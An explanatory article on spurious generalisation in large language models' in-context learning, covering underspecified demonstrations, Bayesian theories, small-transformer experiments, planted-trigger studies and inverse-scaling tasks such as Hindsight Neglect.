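# Spurious generalisation from prompts in large language models

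## What the examples in a prompt leave open

Spurious generalisation from prompts is an error that large language models make when they learn a task from examples. A user gives the model a few worked examples, followed by a new input to answer. Usually several rules fit the examples, and the model sometimes applies one that fits by accident instead of the one the user had in mind. Other names for the problem in the research literature include shortcut learning and spurious correlation.

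### Models, prompts and demonstrations

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word; *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) equates a token to roughly 0.75 English words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the model as a function that takes a finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. To write a sentence, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again.

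The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data, and in post-training, developers refine the result for particular uses. Both stages adjust the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls these fixed weights "frozen".

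A prompt is the text a model receives as input, which may include a question, instructions, earlier conversation or whole documents. A demonstration is an example in the prompt that gives an input and its answer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe a small case in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. The prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". The expected continuation is a French farewell, although no instruction mentions French or translation. This is an example of in-context learning, which means doing a task from demonstrations or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

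Researchers disagree about how much of this is learning in the ordinary sense. A model trained on a lot of French needs the two greetings only to identify which of its skills the user wants. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this skill recognition, and uses the term skill learning for cases where the model learns a function from the demonstrations that was absent from pre-training. In both cases the demonstrations have to single out one rule among many, and the model can generalise wrongly when they don't.

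Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the method at scale with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Researchers had usually prepared a model for a task by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training on thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put as many demonstrations into the prompt as would fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once, typically 10 to 100. They did this partly for convenience and partly because they thought using only a few examples lowered the risk of a large model exploiting accidental regularities in a narrow set of training data.

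A handful of examples gives a model little chance to absorb the quirks of a large dataset, but it also rules out very few hypotheses about the task. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, concluded that prompts leave most tasks highly underspecified. In their view, in-context learning can succeed only if the model already favours the right rule or if something else, such as an instruction, steers it there. They were writing about prompts with about 16 demonstrations. Models can now read far more, but extra demonstrations help only if they are of the right kind.

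### One prompt, two rules

Si and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which the positive reviews are all about films and labelled 1, while the negative reviews are all about restaurants and labelled 0. The table shows a small prompt that follows this pattern, with invented reviews, and then two test inputs.

| Review | Label in the prompt | Answer by sentiment | Answer by topic |
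|---|---|---|---|
| "A tender film, beautifully acted" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I would watch this thriller again tomorrow" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Stale bread and tiny portions" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test: "The best noodles in town" | none | 1 | 0 |
| Test: "A dull film with a silly ending" | none | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the writer of the prompt wants to sort happy customers from unhappy ones. Sentiment is then the *intended rule*, the relation between input and answer that the writer had in mind. Topic is a *spurious feature*, because it goes with the right answer in the demonstrations but not in the task at large, where some diners are pleased and some films are bad. Answering by topic is a *shortcut*, a way of answering that relies on a spurious feature. The prompt is *underspecified* because its demonstrations fit two or more rules equally well. The last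 two rows form a *disambiguating test*, which uses inputs where the intended rule and the spurious feature give different answers. For the noodle review, a label of 1 matches the sentiment rule and a label of 0 matches the topic rule.

Nothing in the four demonstrations makes sentiment the correct choice. An archivist who wanted to separate film reviews from restaurant reviews could have written the same prompt, and sentiment would then be the spurious feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, remark that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it. So a model that classifies by topic here is consistent with its demonstrations, and its answer is wrong only relative to an intention that the prompt did not convey. The error is more serious when the prompt does convey that intention,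 for example through a positive restaurant review labelled 1 or an instruction to classify by sentiment, and the model still classifies by topic. Both cases are called shortcut learning, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Si and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. Let *h*₁(*x*) be the label that sentiment gives to a review *x*, and *h*₂(*x*) the label that topic gives. Every demonstration (*x*, *y*) satisfies *y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*), and every test input satisfies *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*). If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, then

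*h*₁-accuracy = (number of test inputs with *f*(*x*) = *h*₁(*x*)) / (number of test inputs),

and the *h*₂-accuracy has the same form. There are only two labels, so an answer that departs from one rule must match the other, and the two accuracies add up to 1. The difference between them measures the *feature bias*, the model's tendency to follow one feature over another when the demonstrations support both equally. A model that agrees with sentiment on 80 of 100 test reviews has accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2 and a difference of 0.6 in favour of sentiment. GPT-3 did in fact lean strongly towards sentiment on prompts of this sort.

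The test needs both positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. A model that answers 1 to everything would appear to follow sentiment on the noodle review and topic on the dull film. Si and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of each kind, which gives such a model an accuracy of 0.5 on both rules. A model would also score 0.5 if it reserved the label 1 for reviews that are both positive and about films, a third rule that fits all four demonstrations. A score near 0.5 shows that the model follows neither rule more often than the other overall, but not that it is answering at random. Only the separate results for the two kinds of test input can reveal a combined rule.

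More than two or three rules can fit the same examples. Si and colleagues also tested sentiment against review length, final punctuation, the presence of particular words such as "food", and capitalisation. Adding a hundred more positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews would not separate sentiment from topic. A single positive restaurant review labelled 1 would logically rule out topic, but whether a given model responds to that example has to be tested.

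### Three sources of error

In the review prompt, the wrong rule comes from a pattern in the demonstrations. This problem extends beyond classification because developers also use demonstrations to guide agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. *DICE* (2025) describes such demonstrations as mixtures of knowledge that transfers to the new task and details that belong only to the old one. Details specific to the old task can act as spurious cues for the agent's next action.

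The form of the prompt is a separate source of spurious generalisation. Even when the content stays the same, results can depend on the order of the demonstrations, the punctuation between the parts, or the position of an option in a list. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) cite work in which removing just the colon from "Passage: text" made performance unstable, and work in which changing only the order of the demonstrations moved results from nearly the best then on record to random guessing.

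Errors can also arise because the prompt resembles text from training. The survey gives the example of shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 50% or more when decoding the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% at every other shift. The procedure is the same for every shift, so a model that simply applied it should not show such a gap. In another of the survey's examples, a sentence describes Bill Gates visiting a Microsoft building, and a model may report that the sentence presents him as the company's founder. Training text often states this fact, but the sentence does not.

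An experimenter can separate these sources of error by changing one thing at a time. If the error persists after the demonstrations are removed, they did not cause it. Changing the layout but not the content isolates the effect of form. Replacing familiar names or phrases with unfamiliar ones, while keeping the logic of the problem, isolates the effect of resemblance to training text.

In practice, training and the prompt both contribute to spurious generalisation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to format may itself stem partly from training, since a model can learn which layouts tend to go with which tasks. In the review example, the bias towards sentiment presumably comes from training, but it decides the answer only because the demonstrations don't settle whether sentiment is the relevant feature.

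Song and colleagues sort the same errors into two classes. *Acquired shortcuts* are patterns that the model picks up from the demonstrations, such as a word, a concept, a writing style or an overlap between two passages that happens to go with one label. *Instinctive shortcuts* are biases that the model has before it is given any demonstrations. They include favouring certain label words regardless of the prompt, sensitivity to order and format, reliance on prior knowledge, and answering complex problems superficially without working through the steps. Errors from a pattern in the demonstrations belong to the acquired class, while errors from the form of the prompt and from resemblance to training text are mostly instinctive.

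A formal feature such as position can be either an acquired or an instinctive shortcut. If the telling phrase comes at the start of every demonstration labelled 1, position is an acquired shortcut. If a model favours the first option in any list, whatever the options are, Song and colleagues count the preference as instinctive. Their survey also classes a model's tendency to repeat the most frequent label in the demonstrations as an acquired shortcut. Si and colleagues treat that tendency as a nuisance separate from feature bias, and they removed it from their measurements by balancing the labels and correcting the model's output probabilities.

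Song and colleagues believe that instinctive shortcuts can make it easier for a model to acquire shortcuts from demonstrations. They present this more as a hypothesis than a finding, and call for experiments that separate the two kinds of shortcut. If they are right, an experiment that plants a pattern in the demonstrations partly measures the model's existing biases.

### Why the error can pass unnoticed

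Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location rather than shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which rule the network had learned.

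Their experiment concerned training, where the wrong rule ends up in the weights. A rule that a model takes from a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt is in use, but a company may run one set of demonstrations over many thousands of inputs, so a wrong rule can still affect many outputs. Detecting the wrong rule poses the same problem in both cases. A writer who checks the review prompt on twenty more reviews from the same two piles will see twenty correct answers whether the model follows sentiment or topic.

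Even more varied inputs can fail to distinguish the two rules. Suppose the rules disagree on 2% of the reviews the prompt will be used on. A random sample of 50 reviews then has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of including none of them. A model that follows topic perfectly would get 98% of the answers right, and someone who saw that score would probably take the other 2% for ordinary mistakes. Those 2% may also be the cases that matter most to the user, such as reviews from the rare pleased customers of a restaurant with a bad reputation.

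In a disambiguating test, the tester deliberately writes inputs on which the rival rules disagree, so the rarity of such inputs is not a problem. But the tester must already suspect a particular rival rule, and Song and colleagues observe that most studies of in-context learning start from shortcuts that the researchers already knew about or presumed.

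## Theory and small models trained from scratch

When two rules fit the same demonstrations equally well, the demonstrations can't determine which one a model follows. One theory is that the choice depends on how plausible each rule was to the model beforehand. Several groups have studied this by training small models on artificial or tightly controlled data, so that they knew exactly which patterns each model had seen.

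### Weighing rules by prior and fit

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model reading a prompt in effect applies Bayes' rule. Pre-training gives each possible task a starting weight, called its prior. Each demonstration then raises or lowers that weight according to how probable the demonstration would be if the task were the right one. For two rival rules,

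posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the demonstrations under one rule divided by their probability under the other.

If the prior odds in the review example are 4 to 1 for sentiment over topic, sentiment starts at 80%. A positive film review labelled 1 is equally probable under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Sixteen demonstrations that fit both rules therefore leave the odds at 4 to 1. Suppose a seventeenth is a positive restaurant review labelled 0. If one label in ten is a mistake, this example has probability 0.9 under topic and 0.1 under sentiment. It is nine times as likely under topic, so the odds become 4 to 9 and sentiment drops to 4/13, or about 31%.

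However, even a small departure from an exact tie can matter. If each of the sixteen demonstrations were 10% more likely under topic than under sentiment, together they would multiply the odds for topic by 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6. The probability of sentiment would then fall to about 47% without any disambiguating example. The wording of the reviews could cause this difference, because the probability of a demonstration depends on its input as well as its label.

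Xie and colleagues proved their result for an artificial language. Each document in it has a hidden *concept*, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens as it goes. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt consists of *n* independent demonstrations that share one concept, *θ*\*. It therefore contains jumps that ordinary documents rarely make, such as the jump from the end of one demonstration ("German") to the start of the next ("Mahatma Gandhi"). The weight of a rival concept *θ* relative to *θ*\* is

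[*p*(*θ*) / *p*(*θ*\*)] × exp(*n* · *r*ₙ(*θ*)), with *r*ₙ(*θ*) = (1/*n*) log [*p*(prompt | *θ*) / *p*(prompt | *θ*\*)].

If *r*ₙ(*θ*) converges to a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, and the prior eventually stops mattering. The proof guarantees this under a condition called *distinguishability*, which requires the rival's predictions within a demonstration to differ from those of *θ*\* by more than the error from the unnatural jumps.

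Sentiment and topic fail this condition in the review prompt because they predict the same label for every demonstration. For concepts too close to tell apart, Xie and colleagues prove the weaker result that errors shrink as the demonstrations get longer, because such concepts give similar answers. But the proof assumes that the test input comes from the same source as the demonstrations. A disambiguating test breaks that assumption by design, so the result doesn't cover the cases where spurious generalisation becomes visible.

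To check the theory, the researchers trained small networks on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Some of the networks were transformers, the design behind most large language models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as predicted. In-context learning failed on prompts built from concepts absent from the training data, as the theory also implies, since no evidence can raise a prior of zero. But reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In one variant of the data, prompts with a few demonstrations did worse than prompts with none. The researchers thought the unusual structure of a prompt might itself have been a distraction.

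### Evidence against a strictly Bayesian reading

Order effects are hard for the theory to explain, because a strictly Bayesian predictor gives the same answer for every order of the observations when the order carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the *martingale property*. For example, a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. It then generates further flips, which are added to the prompt, and predicts again. The generated flips hold no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's prediction should stay the same on average over many repetitions.

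Falck and colleagues ran such tests on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4 often did not. With 100 generated flips, models left that range more often. Most models also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis was false. They also acknowledged that small errors accumulate over long runs, since a 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps.

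In their reply, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and measure how far the models fall short of it. After 256 binary symbols, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than that of the Bayesian predictions, compared with a loss of 1 bit for predicting a fair coin flip. These figures use slightly smoothed versions of the models' probabilities. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially in short prompts, where a symbol that hasn't yet appeared has a frequency of zero.

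The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, since a predictor can break an exact law and still follow it approximately. Neither paper tested a choice between meaningful rules such as sentiment and topic, where nobody knows the model's prior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a looser version of the theory for such cases. It keeps the prior odds but discounts the evidence, so that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations. In the review example, a strictly Bayesian model would multiply the odds for topic by nine for each further restaurant review of the same kind. With a discount, later reviews would count for less, and correcting a strong prior would take more of them.

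A model can also do better on new tasks by departing from the Bayesian answer. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports on transformers trained to infer a numerical relation from examples. Transformers trained on up to about 64 relations closely matched the Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only those relations, and they could not handle new ones. Those trained on many more relations departed from that predictor and could handle new ones. Calling a model "Bayesian" therefore means little unless the prior is specified, and a predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks treats every new task as one of them.

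### Following a rule or copying the nearest example

In the Bayesian account, a model weighs rules. A model could instead compare a new input with the demonstrations and copy the label of the most similar ones. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) separated these possibilities with a *partial exposure test*. Every item has two features, the first either A or B and the second either X or W.

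1. The model sees AX and AW with the label 1, and BW with the label 0.
2. The first feature explains all three labels by itself, since A goes with 1 and B with 0. The second feature can't, because W appears with both labels.
3. The model then has to label BX, a combination it hasn't seen.
4. Under *rule-based generalisation*, it uses the simplest rule that fits and answers 0. Under *exemplar-based generalisation*, it goes by overall similarity. BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so the answers split evenly between 1 and 0.

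For example, let A and B be positive and negative sentiment, and X and W be films and restaurants. The prompt then contains a positive film review and a positive restaurant review, both labelled 1, and a negative restaurant review labelled 0. The positive restaurant review rules out topic as the rule. Yet a model that classifies by similarity will still label a negative film review 1 half the time, because it resembles the positive film review. A spurious feature can thus affect answers even after the demonstrations have excluded it as a rule. The test assumes a preference for simple rules, since a more complicated rule, "1 for anything positive or about films", also fits the prompt and gives the answer 1.

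Chan and colleagues ran the test on small transformers in two ways. In the first, they trained a model directly on the three combinations with fixed labels, so that the information ended up in the weights. This model labelled BX by the rule every time. In the second, they first taught a model to use its context by training it on sequences that showed examples of three classes with freshly assigned labels, followed by another item from one of those classes for the model to label. When they then put AX, AW and BW in its context and tested it on BX, its answers split evenly between the two labels, as expected if it generalised by similarity.

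They interpreted the difference as a built-in tendency of transformers and suggested why each habit could be useful. Comparing whole examples makes sense when there are too few to reveal a rule. Relying on a few features protects a model trained on a large, noisy dataset from accidental correlations. The experiments did not identify what in the network produces these habits. The context training favoured neither, because every question concerned a class already shown and either strategy would have answered it.

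Changing the training data reversed the result for context. Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on partial exposure sequences in which the correct answer for BX was always the label of BW. The items and labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help, and the model learned to answer new sequences by rule. Neither a larger network nor more attention heads (the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one) had this effect.

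Pretrained language models fell somewhere in between. They were tested on phrases such as "a red triangle", with nonsense words as labels. In one prompt, red triangles and red squares were "hib" and blue squares were "fep", and the model had to label a blue triangle. A control prompt left out the red squares, so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well and the answer showed which feature the model favoured. A model with 70 billion parameters favoured colour in the control. When the prompt included the omitted combination, the model followed the predictive feature more often than in the control, whether that feature was colour or shape. A 7-billion-parameter model did this less, and a 1-billion-parameter model answered almost purely by similarity. Chan and colleagues suggest that language is full of rules that depend on a few features, and that only larger models learn this structure.

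### Training a model to disregard a misleading background

In Chan's reversal, the experimenters rewarded the model for ignoring an irrelevant feature. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) tried something similar with photographs. Its main dataset, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. In the training sequences, 90% of the birds of each kind had the matching background. The test used all four combinations of bird and background equally, and the main score was *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination the model handled worst.

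The usual way to train an in-context learner is to show it a series of labelled examples followed by a new image to classify. A model trained this way evidently did not use the examples, since its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with 4 in the context and 84.8% with 512. The task was the same in every training sequence, and the model had stored the answer in its weights. It also appeared to use the background, since it was considerably more accurate on birds with matching backgrounds.

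The researchers made two changes to the training data. The model received each image as a list of 768 numbers, and they shuffled the positions differently for every sequence so that a memorised mapping would not work. They also inserted a test question after every labelled example and trained the model to answer it. The labelled examples kept their misleading backgrounds, but the questions covered the four combinations equally, so a model that relied on the background would get many of them wrong.

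| Training method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Usual method with shuffling | 92.6% | 77.5% |
| Balanced questions | 86.9% | 82.1% |
| Balanced questions with shuffling | 92.0% | 90.2% |

The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 examples in the context. On ordinary Waterbirds, shuffling produced nearly all of the improvement, because the image descriptions contained much more information about the bird than about the background. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a strong signal for the background to every description. On this version, shuffling alone lowered the score because it forced the model to learn from its context, which contained the misleading pattern.

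The effect was far larger in short prompts. A prompt with four examples would usually contain no mismatched bird, which makes it underspecified. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-severe was 10.9% for these prompts with shuffling alone and 61.9% when balanced questions were added. In Bayesian terms, the balanced questions had shifted the model's prior from the background towards the bird.

The repaired learner trained on ordinary Waterbirds told pairs of bird species apart with 99.7% accuracy on new tasks without a spurious feature. On Waterbirds-severe, however, it got every matching bird right and every mismatched one wrong. When the task was to classify the background instead, overall accuracy was 54.4%, little better than chance. The training had apparently taught the model to ignore one particular background signal, but not to work out from the context which feature was misleading.

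The researchers next trained a learner on many tasks built from 191 categories of plants and animals. For each task, they created a new spurious feature by copying part of the description of one category into some examples of the other. The best version scored about 99% on the hard cases in unfamiliar categories, and with 256 examples it reached 92.2% on ordinary Waterbirds, which it had never trained on. It scored only 2.3% on Waterbirds-severe, and it could handle an added background signal only up to roughly 40% of the strength used in that dataset. All the spurious features in its training came from the same copying procedure. The method needs someone to identify the spurious feature in the training data beforehand.

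### Four strategies in one small transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined why a model sometimes stores its training tasks and sometimes learns a procedure that works on new ones. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. They generated a fixed set of ten-state chains and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences drawn from them. The network could learn four strategies, which differ in the evidence they take from the sequence and how they use it.

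| Evidence taken from the sequence | Predict directly from the counts | Identify a training chain and recall its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| How often each state occurs | 1-Gen | 1-Mem |
| Which state follows which | 2-Gen | 2-Mem |

The 1-Gen strategy predicts the states that have been common so far, while 2-Gen predicts the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Both work on chains that were not in the training set. The memorising strategies need a shorter sequence to predict well, but on an unfamiliar chain they use the probabilities of a different chain from the training set.

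Park and colleagues had reported the same four phases in 2024, and Gibson and colleagues worked out what produces them. Every network began with 1-Gen. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains moved on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, while those trained on more switched abruptly to 2-Gen. With up to roughly 7,000 chains, 2-Gen was temporary, and the network moved to 2-Mem after enough further training. The 7,000 threshold is less certain than the 94 because it comes from extrapolating how long that change took.

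The lower threshold depends on whether the network learns 2-Gen before it memorises the chains. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while 2-Gen takes about the same time to form however many there are. Slowing the learning of 2-Gen about doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold. Close to the threshold, the outcome varied with the random starting weights. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some soon learned 2-Gen and others never did. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store.

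The strategies also use different mechanisms. 2-Gen relies on an induction head, a circuit that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In 2-Mem, the network averages information about neighbouring states into a summary called a task vector. When the researchers replaced the summary from one chain with the summary from another, the network predicted according to the second chain. Further tests suggested that the summary encodes how probable each training chain is given the sequence, which is close to what Xie and colleagues supposed a model computes.

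A network that uses 2-Mem will do very well on any test that uses its training chains. Its errors on new chains broadly resemble GPT-4's trouble with uncommon shift ciphers.

### From small models to large ones

Small models are good for establishing causes. Gibson and colleagues could change the speed of one circuit and see the threshold move, and Harutyunyan and colleagues could add a background signal of known strength. No one can do this with the training of a commercial language model. Xie and colleagues point out that it is hard even to tell whether a large training set contains a given task, and without that knowledge, claims about a model's prior are mostly guesswork.

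Findings from small models may not carry over to large ones. The clearest example comes from Chan and colleagues, whose small transformers answered from context purely by similarity, while their 70-billion-parameter model answered partly by rule. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains were also measured in a single two-layer network trained on ten-state chains, and the researchers who trained it expect further stages in deeper networks trained on richer data.

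Mathematical results have a similar limit. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof by Xie and colleagues covers an ideal predictor under stated assumptions and does not show that models use Bayesian inference to handle arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. The coin-flip tests do use large models, but their data is much simpler than what users normally put in a prompt.

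For the same reason, Chan and colleagues' explanation of their language-model results remains a hypothesis. They showed that rule-like training data can make a small transformer follow rules. To show that such data had the same effect on the 70-billion-parameter model, they would have had to retrain it on altered text.

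## Experiments with a misleading pattern in the examples

Researchers outside the large AI companies can choose a commercial language model's prompt but not its training data. Several groups have therefore deliberately put a misleading pattern into the prompt's examples, then tested models on inputs where following the pattern gives the wrong answer.

### Planting a trigger in the demonstrations

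Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, used a *trigger*, a piece of text with no bearing on the correct answer. For film reviews, the experiment works as follows:

1. Choose a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", and a target label, such as "positive".
2. Add the trigger to the end of the demonstrations that have the target label.
3. Add the same trigger to the end of test reviews that have the other label.
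4. Compare the model's accuracy on those reviews with its accuracy when neither the prompt nor the test contains the trigger.

The demonstrations now fit two rules, because a review's sentiment and the presence of the trigger both predict its label. The two rules give different labels for a negative review that ends with the trigger. However, this prompt makes the writer's intention clearer than the film and restaurant example did. Every template that Tang and colleagues list uses labels such as "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad", and a human reader would gather from these that the task concerns sentiment.

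The researchers tested two versions of GPT-2 and four OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, using four demonstrations. They used two sets of film reviews, one set of product reviews, and social media posts labelled as offensive or not. Results from in-context learning vary a lot with the choice of demonstrations, so the researchers averaged over the ten prompts that did best on separate validation data.

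A single trigger word reduced GPT2-large's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 63.46% to 22.01%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the trigger pushed the model towards the wrong label. The trigger sentence lowered accuracy more than the trigger word in all but one of 22 comparisons. The paper gives the trigger word as "Water" in the description of the set-up but as "movie" in the account of the results. The difference matters slightly because "movie" already occurs in many film reviews, both positive and negative.

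An inserted word or sentence might also lower accuracy by making the text harder to understand. Tang and colleagues checked this by putting the trigger only in the prompt, which changed accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than 5 percentage points in 35 of 36 comparisons (the exception was a rise of 6.4 points). Putting it only in the test reviews changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The large drops occurred only when the trigger was in both places, as one would expect if the models had linked it to a label.

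Accuracy fell most when the trigger came at the end of the text and least when its position varied. Repeating the trigger word made the drop larger. Increasing the demonstrations from two to eight generally made it smaller, although OPT-13B did worst with four. The effect persisted with a different template, and also with demonstrations that gave high accuracy on ordinary reviews.

A trigger in only one of a prompt's eight demonstrations did more damage than a trigger in half of them, which is harder to explain. If the model were weighing rules, demonstrations with the target label but no trigger should have counted against the trigger rule. The result makes more sense if the model copies the label of the most similar demonstration, as Chan and colleagues' small transformers did, because a test review with the trigger then closely resembles one demonstration. Tang and colleagues did not test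 this explanation.

### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The trigger word lowered GPT2-base's score by an average of 1.0 point across the three review datasets, compared with 33.7 points for GPT2-large. But GPT2-base scored only 50 to 52% on the unaltered reviews, so the difference is partly because GPT2-large could do the task a little, while GPT2-base couldn't do it at all. The OPT models are a better test, since all four scored at least 80% on the unaltered reviews in every dataset.

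The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the OPT models lost. The first two columns are averages over the three review datasets and the social media posts, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Trigger word, average | Trigger sentence, average | Trigger sentence, product reviews | Trigger word, film directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
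| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

With the trigger word, only the largest model differs much from the others. With the trigger sentence, the averages are almost equal, and on product reviews the largest model lost the least. The last column is for a different task, extracting a director's name from a text about a film. The trigger surrounded the director's name in the demonstrations and an actor's name in the test. Larger models lost less here, and differences in skill can't explain this, because all four started at about 81 to 83%.

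Tang and colleagues' results show only that the largest OPT model was the most susceptible to a trigger word in classification, although they describe the trend as holding for both classification and extraction. Size also doesn't explain the differences between model families. GPT2-large is smaller than any of the OPT models, but it lost far more accuracy than they did to the trigger word on both sets of film reviews.

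### Ten correct examples that mislead

In 2022, the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize invited the public to submit tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks and attributes the larger models' worse results on two of them to demonstrations that are correctly labelled but misleading.

In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten example bets with answers, followed by a new bet. The table shows two of the examples and the new bet.

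| Bet | Expected value | What happened | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Final question: 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

The expected value is the average result if someone took the same bet many times. For the final bet it is

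0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −47 + 0.30 = −46.70 dollars.

Taking the bet was therefore a bad decision that happened to turn out well. But in all ten demonstrations, people won money on good bets and lost money on bad ones. The rule "answer yes if the person won" fits every label as well as the intended rule, but gives the wrong answer to the final question.

The entrant who designed the task chose the bets to create this pattern, but a writer could easily produce it by accident. If each bet has a 90% chance of ending the way its expected value suggests, ten bets will all do so about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Such a prompt wouldn't look odd to someone checking it, because it contains no strange words or mistaken labels.

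Small models scored about 50% on Hindsight Neglect, but accuracy dropped below chance at around 10²² training FLOPs (arithmetic operations used in training). McKenzie and colleagues think the small models could neither do the task nor pick up the misleading pattern, while the larger ones could pick up the pattern. Scores below chance support this, because a model that was guessing would stay near 50%. In a series of models from the AI company Anthropic, accuracy also fell during training at every model size.

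Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell and then rose again as PaLM got larger. Accuracy also fell across three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before reaching 100% with GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do only an easier "distractor task", such as identifying whether the person won, while large models can ignore it and do the intended one. They call this speculative and did not test it. GPT-4's score also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether the version tested had received further training on human feedback.

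The prize can't show how often larger models do worse, because the judges selected tasks for that property. They rewarded 11 of 99 submissions. To guard against tasks that exploited the quirks of one model family, they also ran the submissions on models that the entrants could not use. They awarded none of the larger prizes, in part because many of the tasks did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

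### Repeated answers and interrupted patterns

The other task with misleading demonstrations is Repetitive Algebra. Its prompt contains nine simple equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a new equation whose answer is again 39. The model chooses between 39 and 35.

A model will answer 39 whether it solves the equation or copies the most frequent answer. Only copying the most recent answer produces 35. The task therefore detects a preference for recent examples, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the model did any algebra. In the example McKenzie and colleagues print, the final equation even repeats the ninth demonstration with a different letter for the unknown.

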